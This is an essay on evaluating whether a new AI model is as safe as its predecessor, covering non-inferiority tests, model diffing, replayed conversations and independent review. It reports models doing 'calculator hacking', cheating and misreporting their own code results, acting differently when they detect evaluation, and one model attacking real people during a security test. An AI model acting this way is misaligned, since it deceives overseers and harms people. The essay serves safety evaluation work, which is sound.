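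A developer can support the claim in two ways. In a comparative argument, it uses test results to show that the new model is no worse than the reference. In a comparison-based argument, it reasons that the new model resembles one already known to be safe, such as a diagnostic tool that differs from the hospital's old one only in its interface. It must then also show that the reference is fair, meaning that differences in scope or data don't bias the comparison. If testers tried the old model only on short questions in English, its good results are not a fair standard for a model that will do long tasks in twenty languages.

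Lee and colleagues ask for evidence that is independent, recent and reproducible, from tests that have the same scope for both systems. They found that many authors making comparative claims named a baseline without stating whether anyone had shown it to be safe, or how much worse the new system could be before the claim failed.

Lee and colleagues' own worked example shows how easy it is to get the second point wrong. In a government pilot, a language model replaced one of two people who score bids for public contracts. No correct scores exist, so the test measured how inconsistent the two reviewers were with each other. On 200 invented bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model. Lee and colleagues concluded that the office could safely adopt the model because 2.8% was below a limit of 5%. But in their general formula, the limit applies to the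 difference between the two rates. A limit of five percentage points on the difference would allow a rate of 8%, more than two and a half times the rate for two people.

### A non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test requires the developer to state a margin, which is how much worse the new model can be than the already assessed one and still pass. Medical researchers use such tests to show, for instance, that a drug with fewer side effects works almost as well as the standard one.

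Write $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ for the shares of trials in which each model misbehaves, $n$ for the number of trials per model and $\delta$ for the largest acceptable rise. The test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by $\delta$ or more, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it. The new model passes if

$$\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{old}} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{new}}(1-\hat p_{\text{new}}) + \hat p_{\text{old}}(1-\hat p_{\text{old}})}{n}} < \delta$$

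The square-root term allows for luck. With the factor 1.645, a model that is worse by exactly $\delta$ has about a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose each model gets 3,600 trials and the margin is one percentage point. The reference model misbehaves 108 times (3%) and the new model 115 times. The difference is 0.19 points and the allowance for luck is 0.67. Their sum is about 0.87 points, which is below the margin, so the new model passes. If it had misbehaved 125 times, the sum would be 1.16 points and it would fail.

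The developer also wants an equally safe model to have a good chance of passing, which statisticians call power. For 80% power, if both models really misbehave at a rate $p$, the number of trials per model is about

$$n \approx (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = 6.18 \times \frac{0.0582}{0.0001} \approx 3{,}600$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials.

| Both models misbehave in | Rise to rule out | Trials per model |
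|---|---|---|
| 3% of trials | 3 points | 400 |
| 3% of trials | 1 point | 3,600 |
| 3% of trials | 0.5 points | 14,400 |
| 0.1% of trials | 0.1 points | 12,400 |
| 0.01% of trials | 0.01 points | 124,000 |

For questions with short answers, even the test in the last row is practical. It probably isn't for tasks on which a model works for hours with tools, where rare misbehaviour may matter most. If a model never misbehaves in $n$ trials, its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about $3/n$, by the formula for failure-free records. So if two models each complete 300 trials without misbehaving, either could still have a rate of about 1%.

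The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred runs of one scenario mostly show how a model handles that scenario, so 36 scenarios run a hundred times each provide much less evidence than 3,600 different scenarios run once each.

A new model usually also has to pass tests for several behaviours. With ten behaviours, an equally safe model that has an 80% chance of passing each test has a $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 7,800 trials per model for each behaviour. A developer who doesn't plan for this will probably see an equally safe model fail at least one test, and may be tempted to explain the failure away.

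### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

For updated models, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the developer found "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the earlier version. This reverses the burden of proof, because the developer starts by assuming that the models are alike.

Suppose the developer runs 100 trials of each model, and the reference misbehaves three times and the new model six times. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a rise of almost eight percentage points. If the true rates were 3% for the reference and 6% for the new model, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in four. A test with ten trials of each model would hardly ever detect it, so a developer who tests less can more easily report no difference.

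Large tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the earlier example, 125 failures are not significantly more than 108, but they don't rule out a rise of one point.

### How often a new model behaves like the old one

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well a predecessor's record predicts a new model's behaviour. They had the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

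They also tried the simplest possible forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. This is the assumption behind using the previous model as a reference. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5, up or down. Even so, replaying conversations gave a better estimate than the simple forecast for only 11 of the 20. These were eight of the 11 behaviours that had changed this much and three of the nine that had changed less. So the assumption was a good guess for nearly half of the behaviours, but the developer couldn't have known in advance which ones.

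Replay was much better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7, the latter barely better than chance.

The largest error by Williams and colleagues concerned a kind of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real product, for example in how tools work. They estimate that with a perfect replay environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

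### Searching for unknown differences

A non-inferiority test can only compare behaviour someone has chosen to count. Model diffing is a search for systematic differences between two models without deciding beforehand what to look for. The simplest methods need only the models' answers.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences in how two models behave. Both start by giving the two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the first method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". In the second, a third model reads all the answers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits that model's internal activity into separate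 features. Features that respond more often to one model's answers suggest a difference. The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

They tried both methods on three pairs of models.

| Pair | Known or suspected difference | What the methods found |
|---|---|---|
| A small Qwen model, before and after training on risky financial advice | The trained version gives harmful advice | Both found it |
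| A small Gemma model, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | The hidden assumption | Neither found it; both found that answers had become shorter and worse |
| Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | None known in advance | Both found undocumented changes in style; answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% |

The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time. The Gemma result is more worrying for a safety comparison because few of the prompts could bring out the model's assumption, and even those seldom did. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internal workings might have revealed it.

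They don't consider these methods tested well enough to serve as a safety audit on their own. A search that finds nothing is especially hard to interpret. By the $3/n$ formula, the answers to 1,000 prompts might easily include no example of a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of answers. Before treating such a result as reassuring, a developer could plant a known difference of about the relevant size in a copy of the model and check whether the search finds it.

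Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for differences in skill. Their method, *BehaviorBox*, finds small groups of similar contexts in which one model predicts the text better than another, such as the word "were" in "if you were". Averages over a whole text collection hide such differences. The method could help a tester choose what to examine, but a difference in predicting grammar has no obvious connection with safety.

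Other researchers compare the models' internal representations, the patterns of activity inside each model as it processes text. A crosscoder is a program trained to describe both models' activity using one shared set of features, so a feature that only one model uses points to a possible difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this method to models with different designs and recommends it for discovering "unknown unknowns", but as a first step that needs rigorous validation by other methods. A feature may exist without affecting any behaviour that matters. These methods also need access to the parameters of both models, which outside evaluators rarely get.

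### When test results mislead

Even a large, fair comparison is of limited use if the models behave differently in tests than in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

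If recognising a test changes one model's behaviour more than the other's, the measured difference between them will be wrong. This happened in the small experiment by peralice described in the previous section. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less often than Fable 5.1 without the line about a benchmark, and 46 points less often with it. A developer who tested only with the line would have measured twice the improvement found without it.

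Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had a large one, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. In the added line, peralice also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which might be why the line had an effect.

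During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness of the evaluation was the reason, the newer models' better scores would be poor evidence that they are safer in use.

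A developer who tries to solve the problem by leaving out trials in which a model mentions a test or simulation may lose evidence of bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and they recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even in these cases. Leaving such trials out would also bias a comparison, because it would remove more trials from one model's results than from the other's.

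A comparison between two models needs an estimate of how much recognising a test changes each model's behaviour, and in which direction. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests without estimating this effect. Replayed conversations are a partial remedy, since Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replays as in real use.

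Grading errors can also distort the comparison. Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, and its account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug when the grader marked some of its solutions as cheating. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the old model's lies but only half of the new model's. If the old model lies in 3% of trials and the new one in 4%, the recorded rates will be 2.4% and 2%, so the new model will look more honest even though it lies more often. Someone should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model separately.

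### What deployment records can add

Records of an AI model's behaviour build up quickly. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models released within eight months. A quarter of that total is about 325,000 conversations, and a level crossing might take decades to close that many times. If one of the models had never shown a certain behaviour in its quarter of the conversations, the upper bound on the rate of that behaviour would be about one in 100,000.

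A model's record can include many conversations but cover little calendar time, as with a large fleet of railway equipment. If somebody publishes a way around the model's refusals, thousands of people may try it within a week, and a million earlier conversations would not have revealed the weakness.

People also use a more capable model for different things. A record of answering questions gives little evidence of how a model would behave when running a company's computers for a day. OpenAI's sample excluded business customers, its programming tool and conversations with attached files. Within ordinary chat, changing uses may be less of a problem than expected. Williams and colleagues found that the change in conversations from one model to the next contributed less to their largest errors than the imperfect replay environment did.

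A deployment record is therefore good evidence about fairly common behaviour in ordinary conversations, if somebody has looked for that behaviour. Few people have used such evidence in safety cases so far. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the publications they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

### Which results to reuse, and which tests to repeat

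Developers already build on earlier assessments. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives four reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Using experience with earlier models this way seems sensible, because the conclusion doesn't depend only on the current models being similar to them.

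OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring, deployment simulation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Some of these methods carry over to a new model better than others. The following division seems reasonable.

| Earlier work | What a developer could reuse | When it should do the work again |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | The list, as a starting point | The new model has new abilities, tools or kinds of user |
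| Tests of access controls and other barriers outside the model | The results, if the barriers are the same | The new model is better at getting around barriers |
| Quick capability tests | The tests, but not the old scores | Always, on both models |
| Tests of refusals, honesty and staying within instructions | The tests, but not the old scores | Always, with enough trials for the chosen margin |
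| Long studies with experts, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory | The results, if quick tests show no gain in the relevant skill | The quick tests show a gain, or both models score near the maximum |

A comparison could save the most time on the studies in the last row, because they can take months. It saves little on propensity tests, because a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves.

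#### The case for testing every model in full

One argument for fully testing every model is that a comparison doesn't always take fewer trials. In the earlier example, ruling out a rise from 3% to 4% took 3,600 trials on each of two models. Showing directly that the new model's rate is below 4% would take about 2,000 trials on one model, because the reference model's rate would not have to be estimated. If a regulator can say what rate is acceptable, the direct test is simpler, and whether the new model meets that rate matters more than how it compares with another model.

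One can also argue that new training brings new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so no list of GPT-5's known faults would have included it. Williams and colleagues show that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed the hacking before release, but this requires a new examination of the new model's behaviour.

A full evaluation may miss the same unknown fault as a comparison, because it also consists of tests that somebody chose. For many behaviours, nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate. Fully testing every small update would also take independent evaluators away from the most capable models. The argument for full testing is strongest when the developer has added a new stage of training or given the model new tools, and weakest when the developer has made a small, well-understood change to a recently assessed model.

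### Who should check the claim, and what should end it

A developer has an interest in finding that its new model is no worse than the old one. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases. They also suggest storing approved cases in a registry so that oversight bodies can trace changes between versions.

Outside checkers need more than the developer's report. With only the report, they can find weak reasoning, but they can't discover that a test was too small or badly graded unless that is clear from the report. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms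 in future.

To check a comparison, an outsider should be able to run both models and choose some of the trials. The developer therefore has to keep the reference model available to checkers even after customers can no longer use it. The developer and the outsider should also agree on the margin before anyone sees the results, because a developer who has already seen a rise of 0.8 points could argue for a margin of one point so that the new model passes.

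Outsiders can do some checking without private data. OpenAI had five of its models write new final replies for about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from public conversations were informative, though weaker than those from recent private ones. Older conversations may not reveal the same failures as current use.

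The claim should also state what would make it no longer valid. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to name the changes that require a new validation. For a comparison, these would include further training, new tools, weaker safeguards and any new doubt about the reference model's own assessment. The next model should normally be compared with the last fully assessed one, so that small losses can't build up from one model to the next.

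A developer should also be ready to withdraw the claim if results from real use contradict it. Suppose it predicts 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. If that prediction is right, a sample of 100,000 replies would contain seven or more cases only about once in 500 times. The developer could therefore promise in advance to withdraw that part of the claim if it counted seven. GPT-5.4's actual rate was about 35 per 100,000, so the developer would probably have counted seven cases within the first 20,000 replies it checked.
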